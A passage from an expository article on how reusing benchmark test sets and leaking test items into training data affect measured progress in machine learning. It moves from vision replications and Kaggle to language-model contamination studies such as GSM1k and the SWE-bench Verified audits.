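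Tracing each item to its source reveals most of these faults, because the label can then be compared with what the original researchers measured and wanted to know. A computer can find exact duplicates without this history, but it cannot discover from the numbers alone that a class represents an individual pig. Tracing also gets harder with time. Swelam and colleagues had to recover dead links from the Internet Archive, and for half of the UCR datasets they could not establish whether the training and test series came from separate sources.

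## Rebuilt test sets in vision, and why the damage was small

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two famous image benchmarks, have documentation good enough for others to repeat their construction, whereas nobody can now trace the origin of many time series datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each and rescored the old models.

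### How the new images were chosen

CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Its makers paid students to pick out pictures that clearly showed one of the ten classes. Recht and colleagues repeated the process in four steps:

1. They matched every CIFAR-10 picture to its exact copy in Tiny Images, which revealed the search word behind it, and kept the 25 commonest words for each class.
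2. One author played the student. He or she looked at the CIFAR-10 pictures for a word, then followed the original instructions to choose new ones from the unused pictures. This gave about 9,000 candidates.
3. A second author played the supervising researcher and threw out unclear pictures.
4. They drew about 2,000 pictures in the original proportions of search words and removed near-duplicates, including near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures.

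The most common search term in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. The team ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was complete.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to the photo site Flickr and collected pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set and choose new pictures with the same mix of frequencies. The new test set has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

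### Large drops, same order

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Retuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third, though its accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

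The table applies the inflation formula to four pairs of models. Cuda-convnet and AlexNet are early convolutional networks, which became the dominant type of neural network for image recognition after 2012. The two ResNets are later, deeper convolutional networks. PyramidNet and PNASNet were the most accurate models on the old test sets.

| Benchmark | Older model, old → fresh | Newer model, old → fresh | Gain on old set | Gain on fresh set | Inflation |
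|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet, 88.5 → 77.5 | PyramidNet, 98.4 → 95.5 | 9.9 | 18.0 | −8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, 93.5 → 85.2 | PyramidNet, 98.4 → 95.5 | 4.9 | 10.3 | −5.4 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 56.5 → 44.0 | PNASNet, 82.9 → 72.2 | 26.4 | 28.2 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, 78.3 → 67.0 | PNASNet, 82.9 → 72.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | −0.6 |

The inflation is negative in all four pairs, so the old test sets understated progress in percentage points. A straight line fits the results for all the models closely. If a model scores $o$ on the old set, its score on the fresh set is about $1.69\,o-72.7$ on CIFAR-10 and $1.11\,o-20.2$ on ImageNet. For any line with slope $s$, the inflation between two models on it is

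$$(o_B-o_A)-s\,(o_B-o_A)=(1-s)(o_B-o_A),$$

so a slope above one means negative inflation and a slope below one means positive inflation.

### What the slope can and cannot rule out

If adaptive reuse had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most accuracy. Suppose a third of every point gained on the old images came from fitting those particular images. If the new images were equally hard, a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy would then have a slope of about 0.67. If the field had stopped making real progress, the line would be flat. The observed slopes are greater than one, so the drops shrank as models improved.

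Harder pictures alone can also steepen the line, as in the simple model of skill and difficulty, which weakens this argument. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies removes most of this effect. PyramidNet's gain over ResNet-110 is then 0.63 on the old CIFAR-10 set and 0.65 on the new one, and its gain over cuda-convnet is 0.94 on both. On this scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the main summary all lost between 0.42 and 0.47, although their accuracies ranged from 86% to 98%. A uniform rise in difficulty would have this effect. These results leave little room for extra overfitting by the later models, but they give no sign that those models were more robust either.

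On ImageNet, the conversion slightly reverses the result. PNASNet's gain over AlexNet is 0.79 on the old test set and 0.74 on the new one, about 6% less. Mild overfitting could explain the difference, or the new images could vary more in difficulty. Either way, at least nine tenths of the progress from AlexNet to PNASNet is real.

An equal effect of reuse on every model would not show in the slope, but Recht and colleagues offer evidence that the way they selected pictures was another cause of the drops. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, one from pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected and one from the most frequently selected pictures in each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the first and 2.1 points above it on the second, compared with 11.8 points below on the main set. Accuracy varied by about 14 points across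 the three sets, even though the source and the labelling task were the same.

### How annotator noise made ImageNet's replacement harder

The main new set was supposed to match the old one in selection frequency, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. The old pictures had already passed ImageNet's quality check, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. A Flickr picture selected by seven out of ten workers is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance.

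A toy model from the paper shows the size of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which is shifted upwards, in ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched set is a mixture in which only a share

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered. With 40 workers, the figure is 9%.

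The problem was hard to see in the original judgements, because the team had used them for the matching. In those judgements, the new pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, 73% against 71%. Engstrom and colleagues collected up to 40 new judgements per picture, with better pay and stricter screening of workers, and found averages of 80.7% for the new pictures and 85.2% for the old. When they rebuilt the set from the original data using only five workers' judgements per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

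They then estimated how the models would have scored on new pictures with the right mix of selection frequencies. Simple reweighting with the new judgements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise remaining in those judgements reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that last estimate, annotator noise explains roughly 8 of the 11.7 points. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the cruder corrections account for more than half of the drop.

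The correction also lowers the slope in their sample of models from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. For AlexNet and PNASNet, whose scores on the old set differ by 26.4 points, a slope in that range means the old set inflated the gain by between −2.6 and +2.1 points. The ImageNet results are therefore no longer evidence that the old test set understated progress, but any overstatement is small. The uniform effect of reuse is also at most the remaining 3.6 points, unless the new pictures are easier in some unmeasured way. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of this remainder comes from differences between individual workers and from changes over the years in how workers judge pictures.

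### Fifty thousand lost digits

MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the early 1990s, allows a cleaner test. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the missing digits from the original government collection. Only a vague description of the image processing survived, so they adjusted their program until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel.

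No one had tuned a model to the lost digits, which came from the same process as the released ones. A convolutional network of 1990s design misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the lost ones. The difference of 0.26 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, is trivial for accuracy but means almost a third more errors. Yadav and Bottou found that other methods also tended to make more errors on the lost digits, though mostly within the margin of error. The official test set still led to good choices of model settings. The best number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier was the same on both sets. The best size for a simple neural network was 700 hidden units on the official digits and 1,100 on the lost ones, but networks in that range performed almost equally well.

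Uniform overfitting would produce a small, roughly equal loss for every method. The same pattern would appear if the 10,000 released digits happened to be slightly easy, since every method is scored on the same digits. The official set is not a perfect random sample of the 60,000, because half of its digits come from only 48 census employees with very neat handwriting. The comparison between methods holds under either explanation.

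### Kaggle's private scores

Kaggle competitions remove the doubt about how well the fresh data match, because the organisers normally split one test set at random. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public scores that entrants saw during a competition with the private scores that decided it. They used 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For the 34 scored by accuracy, they averaged the difference over the set $C$ of all submissions to a competition:

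$$\frac1{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\big(\text{public}_i-\text{private}_i\big).$$

Most of these averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread evenly around zero. Luck alone would produce this pattern, whereas overfitting would push the averages up. In the most popular competition, with more than 35,000 submissions and about 249,000 public test items, public and private scores were nearly identical even among the top 10% of submissions. Public scores were about 1 point too high among the top submissions to an insurance competition and about 1 point too low in a speech recognition contest.

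Five competitions had much larger differences. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a proper random split. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 items, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers with known faults. That is fair for the faulty split and for the tiny private sets, which mainly add noise. But theory predicts overfitting when a public set has only 90 items, so excluding such cases means the reassuring result applies only to competitions with large test sets. Based on the pattern across competitions, the team suggests 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

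Their most sensitive test estimated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In most of the popular competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would explain. The top submissions deviated most and each team's first submission least, as one would expect if people slowly adapted to the public scores. But with over 100,000 test items, such a test detects even differences too small to matter.

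Deliberate tuning to the public ranking can still badly hurt an entrant's final rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest in particle physics with nearly 2,000 participants, in which Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which had a sharp peak absent from the private data. The eventual winner had a solid lead. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary a lot.

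### A slope below one in question answering

In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Within four years of SQuAD's release in 2016, the best models scored more than 40 points above the original baseline.

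In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues wrote new questions by nearly the same procedure. They took the passages from 48 unused articles on the original list, in the versions online in June 2016. They then rescored over 100 models that developers had uploaded to the competition's server, so each model ran exactly as it had the first time. The old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average.

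The slope was 0.92. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the points lie close to a straight line and do not level off at the top. But a slope below one means positive inflation, of $(1-0.92)\times40=3.2$ points on a gain of 40, so about 8% of the progress is missing on the fresh questions. Slight differences between the original and fresh questions could explain this. Removing badly written questions by hand made almost no difference to the results, so they are probably not the cause.

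A second comparison uses SQuAD's existing questions. SQuAD has a development set with public answers, which developers use heavily to choose models, and a hidden test set, on which they see only their scores. If heavy reuse greatly inflated scores, models should score much higher on the development set than on the test set. The two scores closely matched for all but three models.

The type of text mattered far more than reuse. Models lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points on passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews, respectively. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions per set and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The slopes for the three sets were 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, so better models lost less. As on CIFAR-10, a change in difficulty can easily produce slopes above one and hide modest overfitting.

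### Testing the explanations

In the worst case, a few thousand adaptive queries could inflate measured accuracy on a test set of this size by many percentage points. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this did not happen, and each implies a prediction we can check against the numbers.

**Models make similar errors.** Mania and colleagues found the overlap not only among published ImageNet models but also within an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search were 96.8% accurate on average, and any two were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of pictures. If $p$ is the accuracy and $\eta$ the rate of agreement, the correlation between two models' errors is

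$$\rho=1-\frac{1-\eta}{2p(1-p)}=1-\frac{0.025}{0.062}\approx0.6.$$

Choosing the best of 200 such designs on 10,000 test pictures would overstate its accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the designs' errors were independent. Choosing on 100 pictures would still overstate it by about 3 points.

Testing two classifiers on the same items measures the difference between them more precisely than either one's error rate, because the errors they share cancel. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test items, on which one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. Suppose that 40 items fool only the first and 10 fool only the second. The difference of 30 errors then has a standard error of only $\sqrt{40+10}\approx7$. The second classifier's lead stays significant at the 95% level even as one of 4,545 planned comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments,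 the first classifier's own error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, which is more than the 0.3-point lead. This explains why reuse distorts rankings less than scores. The calculation assumes that researchers planned the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover an analyst who decides what to try next after seeing each result.

Mania and colleagues also give a bound for adaptive choices, but it holds only if a fairly small group of models can stand in for every model researchers might have tried. Nobody has checked this for a whole field. Their highest estimate, about 100 million testable models on ImageNet, assumes that models err independently on all but the easy pictures, and they acknowledge that real models do not.

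**Many classes weaken an attack.** The protection that Feldman and colleagues proved has a limit. With $m$ classes, their bound on the gain from $k$ queries is of the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\ln n}{n}\right\}.$$

Going from 2 to 1,000 classes divides the first term by 22. But the second term does not contain $m$, and it becomes the larger one after about $n/m$ queries, or sooner because of the logarithm. On ImageNet that is at most 50 queries. The only attack known to the team that reaches the second term requires the test inputs and an impractical amount of computation, so in practice the protection lasts longer than the formula guarantees. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) has since established how the largest possible gain depends on the number of classes.

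Having many classes makes a deliberate attack on a test set harder, but it is not needed to explain why honest researchers did so little damage. If it were the main protection, two-class problems should show clear damage, and they do not. In the Kaggle study, 40 competitions used AUC, a measure of how well a model tells two classes apart, and most of their score differences also centred on zero. CIFAR-10 has a hundredth as many classes as ImageNet, and reuse did not damage it more.

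**Successful models have short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who knew everything about machine learning when the test set appeared and has slept ever since. They count how many bits of instructions this expert would need to reproduce a model. The expert has never seen a test score, so anything that later researchers learned from the scores has to be in the instructions. There are only $2^b$ possible instructions of $b$ bits, and one can treat them all as models fixed in advance. With $N$ test items and true error rate $p$, the test score understates the error by at most about

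$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln2\;p(1-p)\,(b+17)}{N}},$$

where the 17 extra bits pay for 95% confidence and for not knowing the length beforehand.

ResNet-152 has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, but the expert doesn't need them, because training on the public data produces equally good ones. Arora and Zhang described the network in 426 bits. On ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 4.49% of the time, and by the formula the true rate is at most 7.39%. This is one of the few guarantees that give a useful number for a real model. It is still too loose to confirm progress, because the 2.9-point margin is larger than ResNet-152's 0.8-point lead over DenseNet-264, the other network they described.

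The count also depends on some judgement. The 426-bit description is for an expert who already knows AlexNet, on the grounds that its designers developed it on an earlier version of ImageNet. For an expert who doesn't know AlexNet, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. A different way of counting English words raises it to 9.49%.

**Researchers are not adversaries.** In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt describe two harmless habits. One kind of analyst gradually forgets, so that each result counts for $\lambda$ times as much one step later. After $t$ queries, the error is then of the order of

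$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln t}{n}},\qquad K=\frac{\ln\big(1/(1-\lambda)\big)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $K$ is 1 and the error is about as small as for models fixed in advance. With $\lambda=0.9$ the error is about 5 times as large, and with $\lambda=0.99$ about 21 times. The benefit therefore depends on researchers forgetting quickly, which vision researchers do not seem to do. ResNet and DenseNet still used AlexNet's training tricks and testing routine.

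The other kind of analyst relies most on early results and pays less and less attention to new ones. This better fits how later models built on AlexNet, but the proof assumes that the organiser adds noise to the scores, which none of these benchmarks did. Arora and Zhang object that the forgetting hypothesis is untestable and gives no advice on how to avoid overfitting. The hypothesis may be testable, since researchers could study which old results new papers build on, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a real field.

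None of the four explanations is proven, and all four could be true. The evidence best supports a simple account, in which choosing among hundreds of similar models on 10,000 or more items can add only a fraction of a point to the measured score. A larger effect requires someone to combine many scores the way an attacker would.

### When reuse does little harm

The benchmarks in these studies shared four features, and the time series archives lack some of them.

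- **The test set is large.** The official test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SQuAD have about 10,000 items, and ImageNet's has 50,000. Work on automatic tuning points the same way. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which tuned models did worse on new data mainly when a dataset had about 1,000 observations or fewer, and in which longer searches did not make the loss more severe. Many UCR and UEA datasets, some with only 15 test series, break this condition badly.
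- **The competing models make similar errors.** This holds for variants of one neural network, but much less for a comparison between, say, a deep network and an ensemble of decision trees. The time series finalists are of very different types, so their luck on a small test set cancels less. On AtrialFibrillation, where networks do no better than guessing once selection on the test set stops, there may be hardly any shared skill to make their answers alike.
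- **No model trains on the test items.** The sleeping expert can rebuild ResNet-152 only because its training data contain no test labels. If they did, a short instruction to train on them could carry every answer. Most time series work meets this condition. Exact duplicates break it in 17 UCR datasets, with little effect on the archive average. Language models that learn from the web are a different matter.
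- **One method gets one score.** An ImageNet model uses the same settings for all 1,000 classes, and a Kaggle entry succeeds or fails as a whole. HIVE-COTE 2 and ROCKET also keep one default setting across the archive. Jung and Kim's protocol breaks the condition by choosing among up to 24,000 combinations of setting and checkpoint separately for each dataset. Naming one combination takes 14.6 bits. For a choice among that many fixed candidates, the bound from the theory section allows an excess of 1.1 points on 50,000 test items and 66 points on 15. The 30 UEA datasets together require 30 such choices, or about 440 bits, slightly more than Arora and Zhang needed to describe the whole of ResNet-152.

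## When test questions reach the training data of language models

Reusing a benchmark was fairly harmless in computer vision partly because the test items stayed out of the training data. Language models learn from web text that may include them. A verbatim copy of a test item lets the model recall the answer. A paraphrase can do the same, but is harder for developers to find and remove. Both count as contamination. A model can also practise the task by training on other questions of the same type and format. This is not contamination, because it reveals no test item, and it affects scores differently.

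Suppose that models A and B would answer shares $a$ and $b$ of unseen questions correctly, and that B has also memorised a random share $p$ of the test. B's score is then

$$b+p(1-b),$$

and if A has memorised nothing, the inflation of progress is $p(1-b)$. Memorising 10% of the questions adds 5 points to a model that would have scored 50%, but only half a point to one that would have scored 95%. If both models have memorised the same share, the measured gain shrinks to $(1-p)(b-a)$, so the benchmark understates progress, as the duplicated series in the UCR archive do.

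Training a model on a type of question raises its scores on old and fresh questions of that type alike. Comparing scores on the old test set with scores on a fresh one of the same type therefore shows no inflation, even if a newer model's whole lead comes from more of this training.

### Searching the training data

Developers commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, in a summary of earlier work, that searching for matching strings misses paraphrases and can miss training sets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compares 1,535 new training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. It looks for shared passages, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks that overlap in meaning.

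Only people with access to the training data can run such a search. Finding no matches in 1,535 added tasks does not rule out matches in the web text used earlier to train the underlying model. The comparison also excludes the benchmarks' reference answers, so it could miss a text that contains a solution without the question.

### A thousand new maths problems

Outsiders can write new questions instead. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a private counterpart called GSM1k. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write a new one that needed the same number of steps, without using language models. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and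 the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. It also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

Several checks suggest that GSM8K and the new set are about equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets, though they solved very few problems in either.

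The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. All six models in Microsoft's Phi family did worse on the new problems, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. Every model from the company Mistral except its largest also did worse, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Scores for the strongest models of the time hardly changed. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro about half a point, while Claude 3 Opus gained 2.2.

The published scores allow a calculation of inflation for pairs of models, in percentage points.

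| Older and newer model | Older, old → fresh | Newer, old → fresh | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 14.1 → 11.6 | 50.2 → 44.8 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x22B | 39.1 → 36.4 | 76.7 → 74.8 | 37.6 | 38.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 76.0 → 75.0 | 93.1 → 92.9 | 17.1 | 17.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, Phi-2 | 55.2 → 54.4 | 56.6 → 50.4 | 1.4 | −4.0 | 5.4 |

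If the sampling errors are independent, each inflation estimate has a 95% margin of roughly 4 to 5.5 points. None of the first three clearly differs from zero, and in each, at least nine tenths of the measured gain remains on the new problems. In the last pair, however, Phi-2, a much smaller model than Llama-2-70B, was slightly ahead on the public problems and 4 points behind on the new ones. Contamination is therefore a bigger danger when two models have similar scores than when one is far ahead.

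Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores dropped only slightly. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. They lean towards the second, because it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data carefully for only its largest model.

The formula for memorised questions supports this reading. Llama-3-8B's drop of 5.4 points is the size expected if the model had memorised about 10% of GSM8K. The same amount of memorisation would produce a drop of only 1.9 points for Llama-3-70B on fresh problems. Its measured drop was 1.1 points, give or take about 3 points, so the larger model may have seen just as much of the test.

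### Probing a model's memory

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation in the models themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and text from its training data tends to get a higher one. For a problem with $c$ characters, the team computed

$$\frac1c\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each piece of text given what precedes it. Models that gave GSM8K problems higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

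The exceptions show why the probe can't settle individual cases. The basic version of Mixtral-8x22B gave the problems the lowest probability of any model and its chat version gave them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd, a maths model, lost 7.2 points despite giving the problems a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model to grade steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K solutions. Exposure to a few test items also need not inflate a score, since the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

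### Altered questions and newer ones

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the rates of logical errors on original and altered GSM8K questions. The rate was 6 points higher on the altered questions for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points higher for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 point higher for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 2 points lower for Phi-3 Mini 4K, although that model had scored 4 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

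The disagreement may arise because an altered question may keep the original story and order of steps, so a model that has memorised the solution can still use it with different numbers. *ConStat* (2024) addresses part of this problem by separating the effect of a question's exact wording from the effect of the particular questions in the benchmark.

Correcting scores based on overlap alone can produce large errors. *DCR* (2025) estimates a contamination rate for each model and multiplies the model's accuracy by one minus that rate. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 36.1% on GSM8K, so its score fell from 59.5% to 38.0%. This assumes that contamination produced 36.1% of the model's correct answers, including answers the model could have worked out anyway. The 21.5-point reduction is hard to reconcile with the 1-point difference on altered questions, even if the two tests used somewhat different versions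 of the model.

Another approach is to test a model on questions that appeared after its training ended. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, supplies new ones every year. Copies of these questions can't be in the training data if the developer's stated cut-off date is correct and the model had no later training. The new questions may still resemble older ones, and developers can still train models on competition maths.

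Dated questions also vary in difficulty from year to year. Comparing models with different cut-off dates can help. If each model's accuracy falls just after its own cut-off, contamination is a better explanation than a sudden rise in difficulty. But this comparison needs many questions, and the AIME sets from 2024 and 2025 have only 30 each. For a model that gets half of a set right, the standard error is 9 percentage points. The questions also soon become old enough to appear in training data. By October 2026, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* included both years among the benchmarks it checked for leaks.

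The GSM1k results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The strongest of these scored only slightly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but that does not establish that newer models are free of contamination. By mid-2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, which makes contamination hard to detect from their scores. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from harder tasks, such as repairing software.

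### The fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes real bug reports and other requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives one of these requests and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 of them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability.

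OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three companies' models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. These results undermine the idea that leading developers keep test items out of their training data. They do not show how many points the models gained from this exposure, because OpenAI gave examples but no rate for the whole benchmark.

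Memorisation helps a model more here than in GSM8K because some of the tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass such a task even though a good programmer would fail it. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included both an "edit_only" parameter, which was required by the tests but not by the description, and the software version that had introduced it.

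The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, so a few faulty tasks can affect a score by slightly more than the six-month gain. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so the 6.2 points are not an estimate of inflation.

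OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but it withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit with AI agents and a researcher's final judgement found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and that a review by software engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others.

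OpenAI therefore no longer recommends either benchmark for measuring coding progress. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing, because reports and fixes from public projects were never intended as test questions.

### Practising the task

Developers can improve a benchmark score without any test item in the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains a model on the highest-ranked ones. Even these documents resemble the questions only moderately, so the method is closer to selecting relevant material than to leaking test questions.

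Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice distorts comparisons. They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the amount of computation used in the main training run, $r$ the accuracy of random guessing and $\epsilon$ noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older ones that used the same computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

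They then gave every model the same extra training and retested it. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests. When only older models were compared, those given the training scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, similar to the newer models' original lead.

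The best evidence that memorised questions did not cause the newer models' lead comes from changing the question format. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag, two other sets of questions, checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had almost no lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU itself, the lead fell to 0.8 points when they stopped listing the options. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing more.

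The conclusion is less certain for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 maths problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test, so the older models may have acquired a skill that the newer ones already had. Equal scores after this training therefore do not prove that the models were equally able before it. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it does not rule out real progress from larger training runs or from smaller models that cost less to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training computation.

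Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, need far less outside data to give models the same preparation. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format.
2. It answers the benchmark questions many times, and the method rewards answers that agree with its own most common answer. It never sees the correct ones.

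They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In the original papers, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. After the preparation, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage, so familiarity did not explain every gain.

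To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel prepared models on one half of a maths benchmark and tested them on the other. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, which is good evidence that the preparation didn't merely fit the questions used in it. But both halves had been public for years, so the models may already have memorised some of the answers, and the preparation might have helped them recall those answers more reliably. Only a test on newly written questions could rule this out.

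### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena avoids a fixed list of questions. Since 2023, visitors have typed in their own requests, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share

$$\frac1{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of its contests, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

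Even when the questions are fresh, a company can test several variants of a model and publish only the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on a leaderboard and could keep the scores private. Meta tested 27 leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

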